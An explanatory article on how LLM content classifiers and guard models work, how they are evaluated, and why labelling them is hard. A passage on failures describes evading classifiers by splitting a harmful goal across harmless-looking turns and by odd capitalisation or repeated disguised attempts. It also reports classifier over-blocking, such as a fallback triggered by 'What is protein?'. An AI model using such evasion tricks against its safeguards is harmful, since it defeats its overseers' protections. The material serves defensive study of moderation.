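# How LLM Content Classifiers Fail: Multi-Turn Attacks, Ambiguous Content and Adversarial Inputs

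## What content classifiers do and how they fail

A content classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that scores the text people send to a large language model (LLM), or the LLM's replies, against a written policy. Depending on the score, the surrounding system allows the text, blocks it or sends it for further review. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic run classifiers around their chat assistants because the assistants sometimes produce content the companies prohibit, and because there is too much text for human reviewers to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) puts the volume at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

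The policy is the set of rules that defines which content the operator allows. It is usually divided into harm categories. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) used six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A policy also has to separate allowed from prohibited content within a subject. For example, the one behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

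### One message through a deployed system

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released that July, gives an unusually full account of a two-stage classifier system. A small, fast topical classifier first checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas this part of the system guards. If it does, the conversation goes to a safety reasoner, a slower language model trained to apply the policy in detail. The safety reasoner determines where the assistant's reply falls in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the reply if it falls in a high-risk part. A question about Roman history would not reach the safety reasoner. A student's question about why her yeast culture keeps dying would, since it probably counts as biology, but advice about yeast presumably falls nowhere in the taxonomy, so she would get her answer.

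Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family, also have classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it writes. If the pattern of activations suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check evaluates the content. The system then blocks the reply or lets it resume.

Developers put a light classifier in front of a heavier one mostly to save compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a light classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a heavier one. Frequent false alarms from the light classifier are acceptable because its flags only trigger the second check, while a flag from the heavier one stops the reply.

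A content classifier scores each item it reads, and any action depends on the score. Iris Content Guard, an open classifier from the company Reflection, gives each item 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per harm category. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) sets the default threshold at 0.5, and the classifier flags an item if any of its scores reaches that value. For example, it flags a message that scores 0.7 for fraud and close to zero for everything else. Operators can set a separate threshold for each category if they care more about some than others.

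The operator decides what happens after a classifier flags something, and blocking is only one option. Anthropic writes that its system can add to the assistant's standing instructions when a classifier suspects that someone is producing spam or malware, and that the company also issues warnings and closes accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that accumulate enough risk to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. Reflection built its classifier for logged conversations, where a flag moves a conversation up a reviewer's queue without the user noticing.

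Another option is the fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the system for Claude Fable models reruns most blocked requests on an older Claude Opus model and notifies the user, but it rejects outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Even a basic question can trigger one, as "What is protein?" did in June 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

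Classifiers are separate from the assistant's own refusals. Developers train the assistant to decline prohibited requests, which changes its weights, whereas a classifier sits outside the assistant and can stop a reply it has already begun to write. OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the refusal behaviour to make it less likely that both fail on the same request. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, counts a jailbreak (an input designed to make a system produce what its policy prohibits) as successful only if it gets past both. Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks succeeded against one Claude model with refusal training alone, compared with 4.4% when classifiers were added.

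### What the classifier reads

An input classifier checks the user's message before the assistant answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. The two can correctly give different results for the same conversation. Inan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is acceptable, but the answer falls under criminal planning.

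An output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content, because an answer's meaning can depend on the question. "Heat it for ten minutes, then stir in the other one" could come from a sauce recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous. An exchange classifier judges the output together with the input that produced it. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities at about half the rate, but the new classifier used roughly 50% more computation. The lower rate is based on only two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

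Classifiers also differ in how much of a conversation they use. A turn-level classifier scores each turn, meaning one user message and the reply, without the earlier turns. A conversation-level classifier scores the whole conversation so far, so the same message can score low in one conversation and high in another. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) formalizes the conversation-level approach by treating a conversation as a sequence of messages x₁, x₂, …, x_T. After message t, the detector computes a risk score from x₁ to x_t and raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds a threshold τ. Some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user attempts one, others only if the assistant produces prohibited content, so a detector's results on one kind of dataset are weak evidence of how it would perform on the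 other.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can flag permitted content, which is a false positive, or pass prohibited content, which is a false negative. Take an invented test of 1,000 messages, 100 of them prohibited, with the threshold at 0.5:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Permitted | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of prohibited content that the classifier catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted content that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Researchers often fold precision and recall into one figure, F1:

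F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.71. The formula is designed to pull the result towards the lower of the two numbers. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

Recall means little on its own, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system reached 94.8% recall on biology and 80.6% on cybersecurity in a test of deliberately difficult examples, but it gives no precision for that test.

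*PsychoPass*, a 2026 paper on adversarial conversations, tested Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guard model, on six-turn conversations and reported a precision of 0.425, a recall of 0.242 and an F1 of 0.308. Llama Guard 4 missed about three quarters of the conversations it should have caught, and more than half of its flags were wrong. A plain logistic regression fitted to geometric features of the conversations had a higher F1 (0.442) and recall (0.721) but a lower precision (0.318). Precision that low might be tolerable in a classifier that only picks out conversations for a second look, but not in one that cuts users off.

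Changing the threshold does not solve this problem, because the scores of permitted and prohibited content overlap. Suppose that raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 in the invented test cuts false positives from 45 to 9, but the classifier now catches only 60 of the prohibited messages. Precision rises to 87%, while recall drops to 60%. If a chemistry teacher's question scores 0.6 and a disguised request scores 0.55, any threshold that permits the question also permits the request. Only a classifier that better separates the two kinds of content can reduce both errors.

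F1 after the change is still 0.71, although the classifier now produces a fifth as many false positives and misses twice as many violations. Real systems with similar F1 scores can also perform very differently. On user requests, Ovalle and colleagues measured an F1 of 88.8% for their classifier and 88.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model given the same policy. When they set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. They explain that reasoning models like DeepSeek tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so there are few intermediate scores for a stricter threshold to separate, and it misses many real violations.

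### From Llama Guard to conversation-level systems

In 2023, a developer who wanted a guardrail could use a tool built to moderate online posts. Inan and colleagues at Meta objected that such tools enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish between the user's messages and the model's. Llama Guard, released that December, was a small language model fine-tuned on three quarters of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses, with the rest kept for testing. Its input contained the policy, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. Its output began with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word served as the score.

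WildGuard followed in June 2024 with 13 risk categories. It also classified whether a response was a refusal, because harm scores cannot show whether an assistant refuses too much (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a helpful answer and a refusal are both harmless text.

Guard models released in 2025 were less tied to a single policy or a single interpretation of it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented a model that takes any policy the developer writes and reasons through it before giving a verdict. A traditional classifier learns its policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people labelled according to it, so changing a rule means retraining, whereas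 a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy text. Llama Guard had also accepted rewritten policies, but it was fine-tuned on a single taxonomy and did no reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

Much of the research from 2026 is about whole conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that keeps a compact running record of a session, including how far the subject has drifted, what the assistant has already disclosed and whether its refusals are weakening. *Conf-Guard* (November 2026) targets jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. One guardrail in the paper prompts GPT-4.1 in the format Llama Guard used three years earlier, with the full conversation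 history, a list of 13 categories and a request to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line.

However, Iris Content Guard, also from November 2026, went back to a policy fixed in training. It takes no policy text as input and generates no written verdict, and the models Ovalle and colleagues compared it with needed about 2 to 14 times as much computation per item. It still uses the earlier turns as context.

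### Three kinds of failure

Content classifiers do well on standard tests, and Ovalle and colleagues found many models above 95% F1 on several public benchmarks. But such tests contain little of the material that causes the errors that matter most in practice.

A conversation can be harmful even when no single turn is. For example, a homework service might let its assistant help with a paragraph but forbid it to write a whole essay. A pupil asks for an outline, then for an opening paragraph, then for the next one, and after eight requests has an essay. A turn-level classifier correctly flags nothing, because the policy allows each request on its own. Serious cases have the same structure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, and warns that people can combine permissible steps across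 sessions and even accounts to do something harmful.

Other content is hard to classify because reasonable people disagree about it. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this example to show that the same question can be about both medicine and poison. In such cases the classifier may have no right answer to learn, and if the people labeling its training data disagree, the classifier will reflect their disagreement. When Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in their test set, agreement on whether a response was harmful was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

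Some people also shape their text to get a low score from the classifier. Anthropic mentions a harmless example, uNuSuAl cApItAlIsAtIoN. People can read it almost as quickly as normal text, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens, possibly one that its training examples hardly covered. This differs from ordinary error because the person is searching for a version that gets through, while a false-negative rate measured on everyday traffic describes people who ask once and move on. If 1% of disguised versions of a request get through and each attempt is independent, a person who tries a hundred has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

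## Writing category definitions precise enough to apply

A classifier learns a harm category from example texts labeled by annotators (people or other models). Training cannot repair labels that contradict each other. Suppose a policy prohibits harassment but doesn't specify whether harsh reviews count, and the training set contains 100 similar reviews that insult a waiter by name. Annotators flag 60 and pass 40, depending mostly on who read which review. The classifier then learns to score all of them near 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every review and contradict 40 labels, while a threshold of 0.7 would pass every review and contradict 60. In practice, the scores would scatter around 0.6, so incidental differences in wording would determine which reviews are blocked.

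Lasting disagreement over where a category's boundary lies does more damage than random labelling mistakes, which tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured the effect of such disagreement on HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority label was treated as correct. A standard classifier matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts where all three had agreed, but on only 58% of the disputed ones. Some of this drop is built into the test, since at least one annotator had rejected the majority label on every disputed post. Still, the problem is not marginal, because nearly half of the training posts were disputed.

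Two other training methods did not help. One trained the classifier on the split in annotators' votes, such as two thirds hate speech and one third offensive, instead of the winning label. The other modelled 106 annotators separately and averaged their predicted verdicts, which widened the gap from 22 to 28 points. However, this second method lowered the classifier's average confidence when it was wrong about posts on the line between hateful and offensive from 0.71 to 0.50, which would be useful in a system that sends uncertain cases to a person.

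The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their verdicts, which gives a rough check on whether they were careless. In 58% of the pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They apparently saw the same evidence but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech.

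### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree because someone misunderstood the task, because the policy doesn't settle the case, or because they hold different values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues looked for all three causes in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's ratings and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. The differences showed which features of a conversation had led that person to a different verdict from the experts.

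Some annotators rated the whole conversation, although the instructions asked whether the chatbot's reply was safe. They flagged conversations in which the user was abusive and the chatbot replied harmlessly. Clearer instructions and checks on the annotators' work should fix this.

Other annotators flagged replies in which the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the annotators had a reasonable case because the policy did not clearly specify whether changing the subject is good enough. The policy needs another sentence to specify this.

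Differences in values are harder to fix. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot answered warmly about the wonders of nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. The operator can't find out which group is right by writing better instructions, so it has to choose one view or combine the two. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age caused the difference, and their method identifies what people disagree about but not why.

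The flat-Earth case also depends on changing the subject, so one could equally call it a gap in the policy. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary is blurry. Closing a gap means picking a rule that will suit some people's values better than others'.

There is little evidence on how common each cause is. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators reviewed their own disagreements about 47 English Reddit comments. All three had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected admitted mistakes and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining cases, each annotator accepted that the others had a valid reading. But the sample included only comments that all three already considered implicitly toxic,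 and ordinary traffic may well produce more serious conflicts.

Refining the guidelines helps up to a point. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They settled 21 of their first 31 disagreements by discussion and improved the guidelines as they went. They agreed on every post in a batch of safe ones, but in two later batches they still disagreed on 283 posts, mostly about rude, intolerant or threatening content. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) also found that, after a pilot round to fix the guidelines, five annotators almost never chose five different labels for the same item, and the remaining disagreements were concentrated in boundary cases.

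Even specialists with a written policy disagree about some content. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, asked two policy-trained experts to label images. The experts disagreed on 17 of 100 ordinary images and on 24 of 100 that the researchers had selected because models disagreed about them. The difference could be chance in samples this small, but 17% is already a lot of disagreement for trained people.

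### From a paragraph to a constitution

Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco AI Defense, think that gaps in the policy explain much of this and that better writing can close them. Most published policies define a category in a sentence or two. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, the researchers treat such a definition as incomplete when two models from different vendors read it and disagree about a conversation. They then add a ruling instead of asking which model was right.

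The result is a long document for a single category, called a constitution. A strong language model uses it to label each conversation, and the labels can then serve to train or test a cheaper classifier. The harassment constitution runs to more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. If any of these is missing, the model should not flag the conversation. The rest covers boundaries with neighbouring categories, worked examples, rulings on unusual cases and how readily to flag when in doubt.

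Cisco already had most of the material for the constitution, spread across a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt inside the labelling software. These contradicted one another on questions like whether criticizing a public figure's job performance counts as harassment. The team debated each contradiction and wrote down a ruling. Several models then use the constitution to label real conversations. An AI tool traces each disagreement between them to a section and proposes an edit, which a person accepts or rejects.

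The test covered harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, and used two datasets that had not been used to write the constitutions. The first was HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Four people labelled 392 items from it using the full constitutions. The second was WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, Berlin and Swanda drew 200 conversations that Cisco's system had classified as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. Six models labelled each one twice, first with a paragraph definition and then with the constitution.

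The definition mattered more for some categories than for others. GPT-5.4 labelled the HarmBench items under six definitions: four published ones, Cisco's own paragraph and the constitution. Any two sources of labels (the six definitions and the human annotators) disagreed on 209 to 587 items per 1,000 for non-violent crime, but on only 3 to 20 for hate speech. Hate speech has a fairly narrow core, attacks on people for a protected characteristic. Non-violent crime covers anything from copyright infringement to making drugs, so a paragraph cannot settle what belongs in the category.

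Berlin and Swanda then compared three of the human annotators with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reading the same constitutions. They counted how often each trio failed to agree unanimously about the user's intent:

| Category | Three people, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
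| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

In the 91 cases where the human majority and the model majority disagreed, human annotators often picked one category and stopped, for example filing a conversation under financial harm without checking whether it was also a non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming wording, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking for the required elements.

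Berlin and Swanda measured how often each of the other models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on WildChat conversations. With paragraph definitions, the rate ranged from about 2 to 66 per 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and category. With the constitutions, it stayed below 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The largest reduction was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassing intent, where the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.4. At the low end, Gemini's rate on hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7. Much of the improvement came from explicitly excluding cases that models had flagged under the paragraph definitions, such as fiction with no real target or a user swearing at the AI.

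The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most of these cases were ambiguous even under the constitution, with each model citing a different passage of it. When one user asked how people smoke meth, GPT-5.4 flagged the question as seeking help with drug use, while Opus classified it as a request for information. The constitution treats "How do people pirate software?" as informational, but it does not specify whether the same reasoning applies to something more dangerous. More than 30 disagreements concerned role-play aimed at real people, and more than 20 concerned slurs in educational settings.

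A general instruction about how cautious to be did not resolve ambiguous cases, because the models applied it differently. To decide such a case, a person needs a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. A rule could settle that too, but Berlin and Swanda had not found a way to write one.

### Separate labels for intent and content

The constitutions ask for two labels per category. Intent records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm. Content records whether harmful material appeared anywhere in the conversation. Take an employee who uses a chatbot at work, and a colleague called Dana:

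| What happens | Intent | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a message falsely accusing Dana of theft, and the chatbot refuses | Yes | No |
| The employee makes the same request, and the chatbot writes the message | Yes | Yes |
| The employee asks for a summary of a staff forum thread, unaware that it organizes abuse of Dana, and the summary repeats the abuse | No | Yes |
| The employee asks how to tell Dana politely that her reports are late | No | No |

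A classifier with a single "harassment" label has to treat the refusal and the forum summary alike or ignore one of them. With separate labels for intent and content, the operator of a public chatbot can block harmful content and take no action against people who merely ask for it. A company's security team may prefer to log intent, so that it can spot an employee who makes the same request every week even if the chatbot always refuses. Harmful content without harmful intent is a different problem, often caused by a document or search result that contained the material.

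OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) drew this distinction earlier, in a sample spam policy for a classifier that reads its policy as text. The policy has one label for spam that appears in the text and another for requests to produce spam. It gives "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" a spam label for the request and none for the text. Berlin and Swanda apply the distinction to whole conversations, where the request and the harmful material may be many messages apart.

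### How far the Cisco result goes

The study's most striking result, a disagreement rate of 301.0 for people against 84.2 for models, may come largely from one rule. On 392 items, that is about 118 human splits and 33 model splits. Berlin and Swanda's examples of human disagreement include a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, and they note 100 similar cases. The constitution explicitly covers piracy, but three of the four annotators did not flag the question, perhaps because they do not think of piracy as a real crime. If all of those cases are among the 118, people split on only about 18 other items. A one-line reminder to annotators that piracy counts might have removed most of the gap. On harassment, people split on 17 items and models on about 15.

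Berlin and Swanda reply that retraining annotators after every revision costs too much, while a model reads the current text each time. This is a good practical reason to use models, but it gives less support to their stronger suggestion that the documents are too long for people to apply.

Berlin and Swanda weighted their WildChat samples to match harassment's base rate in production traffic, about 0.88%. As a result, one disagreement about a presumably harmless conversation adds about 1 to the rate per 1,000, while one about a suspected conversation adds only about 0.04. A rate of 0.4 therefore corresponds to roughly nine disagreements among the 200 suspected conversations and none among the other 1,000. The constitution seems to have removed false alarms on ordinary conversations, which users would notice, but left a fair amount of disagreement about the suspected ones.

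The harassment constitution is also narrow. Berlin and Swanda report as few as 16 positive cases under it. Two models that pass nearly everything will rarely disagree, so part of the reduction in disagreement may come from flagging less.

Even perfect agreement would not make the labels correct. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. It missed 26 HarmBench items that the human labels counted as harassment, including 17 that asked for invented, defamatory stories about named politicians. All four annotators had flagged all 17. Models that followed the constitution perfectly would have unanimously labeled them as not harassment, so the agreement rate does not help in choosing between the constitution and the annotators. Later revisions raised F1 against the human labels from 0.47 to 0.65, but the constitution still missed 48% of what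 the annotators called harassment.

Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. On 51 questions all nine were wrong. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel is

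n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. When the nine were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas truly independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. At the same correlation, Cisco's three models would amount to about 1.7 votes. Kohli's task is not moderation and the correlation there could be lower, but Berlin and Swanda themselves warn that models may share biases that a comparison between them will not reveal.

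The method also needs a capable model. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models in the test, disagreed with Opus about harassing intent 5.9 times per 1,000 under the constitution, compared with 0.4 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Nano flagged the content in 93% of its disagreements with Opus across the categories. It tended to match alarming words and skip the exclusions that followed them. For example, it treated fictional characters as real targets and flagged people wasting a scammer's time as if they were helping with a crime.

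OpenAI recommends shorter policies than Cisco uses. Its guide says policies of 400 to 600 tokens did best in early testing, although its classifier could give reasonable results with about 10,000. However, when Berlin and Swanda tested the 20-billion-parameter version of that classifier with the full constitutions, it came close to the largest models on most measures. This may be because they gave it one category at a time, and a long document on one category may be easier to apply than a short one on ten. OpenAI found that adding more policies to the prompt lowers accuracy, and its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* puts accuracy across multiple policies at 43.6% for this model and 52.2% for a stronger internal one.

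The authors work for a company that sells this kind of detection. They have not released the constitutions, which contain examples of harmful conversations, so other researchers can copy the format but cannot check whether the rulings are sensible.

### What experts agree on

Raw agreement can look impressive when most content is harmless, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for chance. For two annotators, Cohen's kappa is

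κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them flags. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Suppose one expert flags 30 of 102 posts and another flags 34. If they flagged at random, both would flag about 10 posts and both would pass about 48, so they would agree on 58. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (80 − 58) / (102 − 58), or 0.50. They have covered half of the distance between chance and complete agreement.

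The correction matters most for rare content. If two models each flag 9 conversations in 1,000, but never the same ones, they disagree on only 18 per 1,000. That would be a respectable figure on Cisco's scale, but their kappa is about zero.

The counts of 30 and 34 come from *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026), in which three experts judged 102 Twitter posts from state-backed influence campaigns. The sample was chosen to include many posts on the line between divisive and hateful. The third expert flagged 42. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.50, which is conventionally described as fair to moderate, and all three agreed on 63% of the posts.

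Better models did not resolve the experts' disagreement. Ferrara ran nineteen models on the same posts, and none scored above 0.601 against the majority of the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 against the expert strictest about what counts, who flagged 30 posts, but only 0.36 and 0.48 against the other two. A different model matched each expert best. A developer who tuned a classifier to one expert's labels would get good test results, but the other two experts would often dispute its decisions.

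These posts were deliberately difficult. On a representative sample of 100, Ferrara's detector matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.82, so the low figures apply to borderline posts and not to the whole category. The experts were also applying one broad idea, hostile or divisive targeting of a group. Berlin and Swanda could reasonably argue that a few pages of rulings would have helped the experts agree more often.

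Models given a long and careful specification may still disagree about how to apply it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models OpenAI's full published specification for how its models should behave, and asked whether particular responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. However, the specification is a guide to behaviour, not a classification manual, and the researchers had built the scenarios to bring its principles into conflict.

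Detailed rulings probably help most with questions like piracy, where the operator has a view and only needs to state it. A ruling could also settle whether an attack on a political party counts as hate. Models would then label such posts more consistently, but some of Ferrara's experts would still think the labels were wrong.

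## Deciding how to treat content that stays ambiguous

Some content stays ambiguous under any definition, because the right verdict depends on who is asking, where the text will appear or what it is for. A householder worried about break-ins and a burglar could both ask, "How do burglars open a patio door without breaking the glass?" They are asking for dual-use content, information that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. With fiction, how the text will be used matters more than who is asking. "I know which school your daughter goes to" is a good line for a villain, but a threat if somebody sends it to a neighbour. Abusive text may also be a quotation, as when a teacher pastes in the insults a pupil received and asks for help writing to the parents.

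A longer policy can specify how to treat questions about burglary, but it can't identify who is asking. If 1,000 people ask about the patio door and 10 of them are burglars, blocking the question turns away 990 people with a good reason to ask, while allowing it helps the 10. The operator has to choose one verdict for all 1,000, and would probably choose differently if the question were about nerve agents.

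### A third label for borderline content

The Qwen team at Alibaba gave Qwen3Guard a "controversial" label so that operators can decide how to treat ambiguous content. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* applies the label to content whose harmfulness depends on context, or that operators of different applications may classify differently. Few of the team's about 1.19 million training prompts and responses were of this kind.

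In early experiments, the team noticed that the mix of training data changes how tolerant a classifier is. When they doubled the proportion of safe examples, the classifier began to pass some borderline items that it had flagged before. They used this effect to find the boundary:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two classifiers on half A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one becomes lenient and the other strict.
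3. Run both on half B. If one calls an item safe and the other calls it unsafe, label it controversial.
4. Train another pair on half B and use it to label half A.
5. Split the data again and correct remaining labelling errors, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the teacher.

Each pair of classifiers labels data it was not trained on, because a classifier tends to repeat its training labels, which would hide many of the conflicts. In describing step 2, the Qwen team writes that extra safe examples produced the strict classifier. This contradicts the finding behind the method, so the team probably swapped the two classifiers in the text.

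The finished model can run in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe. The model also assigns a harm category, so an operator could use a different mode for each category. For example, a site for crime writers could allow controversial content in the "violent" category, which includes depictions of violence as well as instructions, and still block controversial questions about drugs.

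The method finds items whose verdict changes with the training mix, which may not be the items people would argue about. For example, both classifiers might confidently pass the patio-door question. Content that is hardly ambiguous can also get the label. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3Guard marked a sentence as controversial, under "unethical acts", for describing how to scrape a little skin off a wart to examine it.

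### How the mode changes the ranking

The mode has a large effect on the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 for user prompts. The table compares it with PolyGuard, the strongest of the other guard models the Qwen team tested:

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
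| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

In strict mode, Qwen3Guard scores higher than PolyGuard on Aegis and lower on ToxicChat. In loose mode, both results reverse. The model is the same in both modes, so these rankings partly measure how closely a classifier's policy matches the policy behind the benchmark's labels.

The Qwen team's reported average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard falls slightly behind PolyGuard. Picking the mode is defensible, since an operator would also choose the one that suits its policy, but this choice wasn't available for the other models in the comparison.

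The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored higher when it was trained with the third label and run in the mode that suited each dataset. Trained with only two labels, it scored 86.1 on Aegis and 71.1 on ToxicChat. With three, it scored 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode and 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode. The two-label version's boundary between labels was a compromise that suited neither dataset.

The mode matters less for responses. The 8B model's two scores differ by less than two points on six of the seven response benchmarks, and it outperforms the other developers' models on average in either mode. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets allow risky questions because the assistant may answer them harmlessly, while others block the questions themselves. An answer also removes some of the ambiguity, because it is fairly clear whether a reply about patio doors recommends a better lock or explains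 how to defeat one.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested strictness more directly in *FlexGuard*. Their annotators sorted 2,000 prompts into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme, and the researchers then varied which levels counted as harmful. They tuned each classifier's threshold for each setting, but the 8B Qwen3Guard's F1 still dropped from 83.0 in the strictest setting to 67.1 in the loosest.

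Part of that drop comes from how the test is constructed. Half of the prompts are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four levels, so the share that counts as harmful falls from 50% to 25%. That change alone would lower the F1 of a classifier that flagged everything from 66.7 to 40. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.7 in the strictest setting, no better than flagging everything, which is arguably more worrying than Qwen3Guard's decline.

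### Supplying the policy at run time

A model that reads the policy together with the content can, at least in principle, apply a rule like "allow threats in fiction, but not threats against real people", which two modes can't express. OpenAI often launches products with a strict policy for its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard and adjusts the policy as it learns what the risks are.

A model of this kind must follow the written policy even when it conflicts with a general sense of what is offensive. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to do this on contradictory examples. For each of seven harm areas, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive versions. In some areas, they also wrote versions with small changes, such as removing one protected group. The same post could violate one version and be allowed under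 another, so a model that ignored the policy would get many of these examples wrong.

The method only works if each policy leads to one clear answer. To check this, the researchers had a language model reword the policy without changing its meaning, and a labelling tool applied both wordings to the same posts. People reviewed the mismatches and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 90%. The finished model outputs a single token in under 200 milliseconds on one data-centre GPU. It reached an F1 of 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, but only 73% on harassment.

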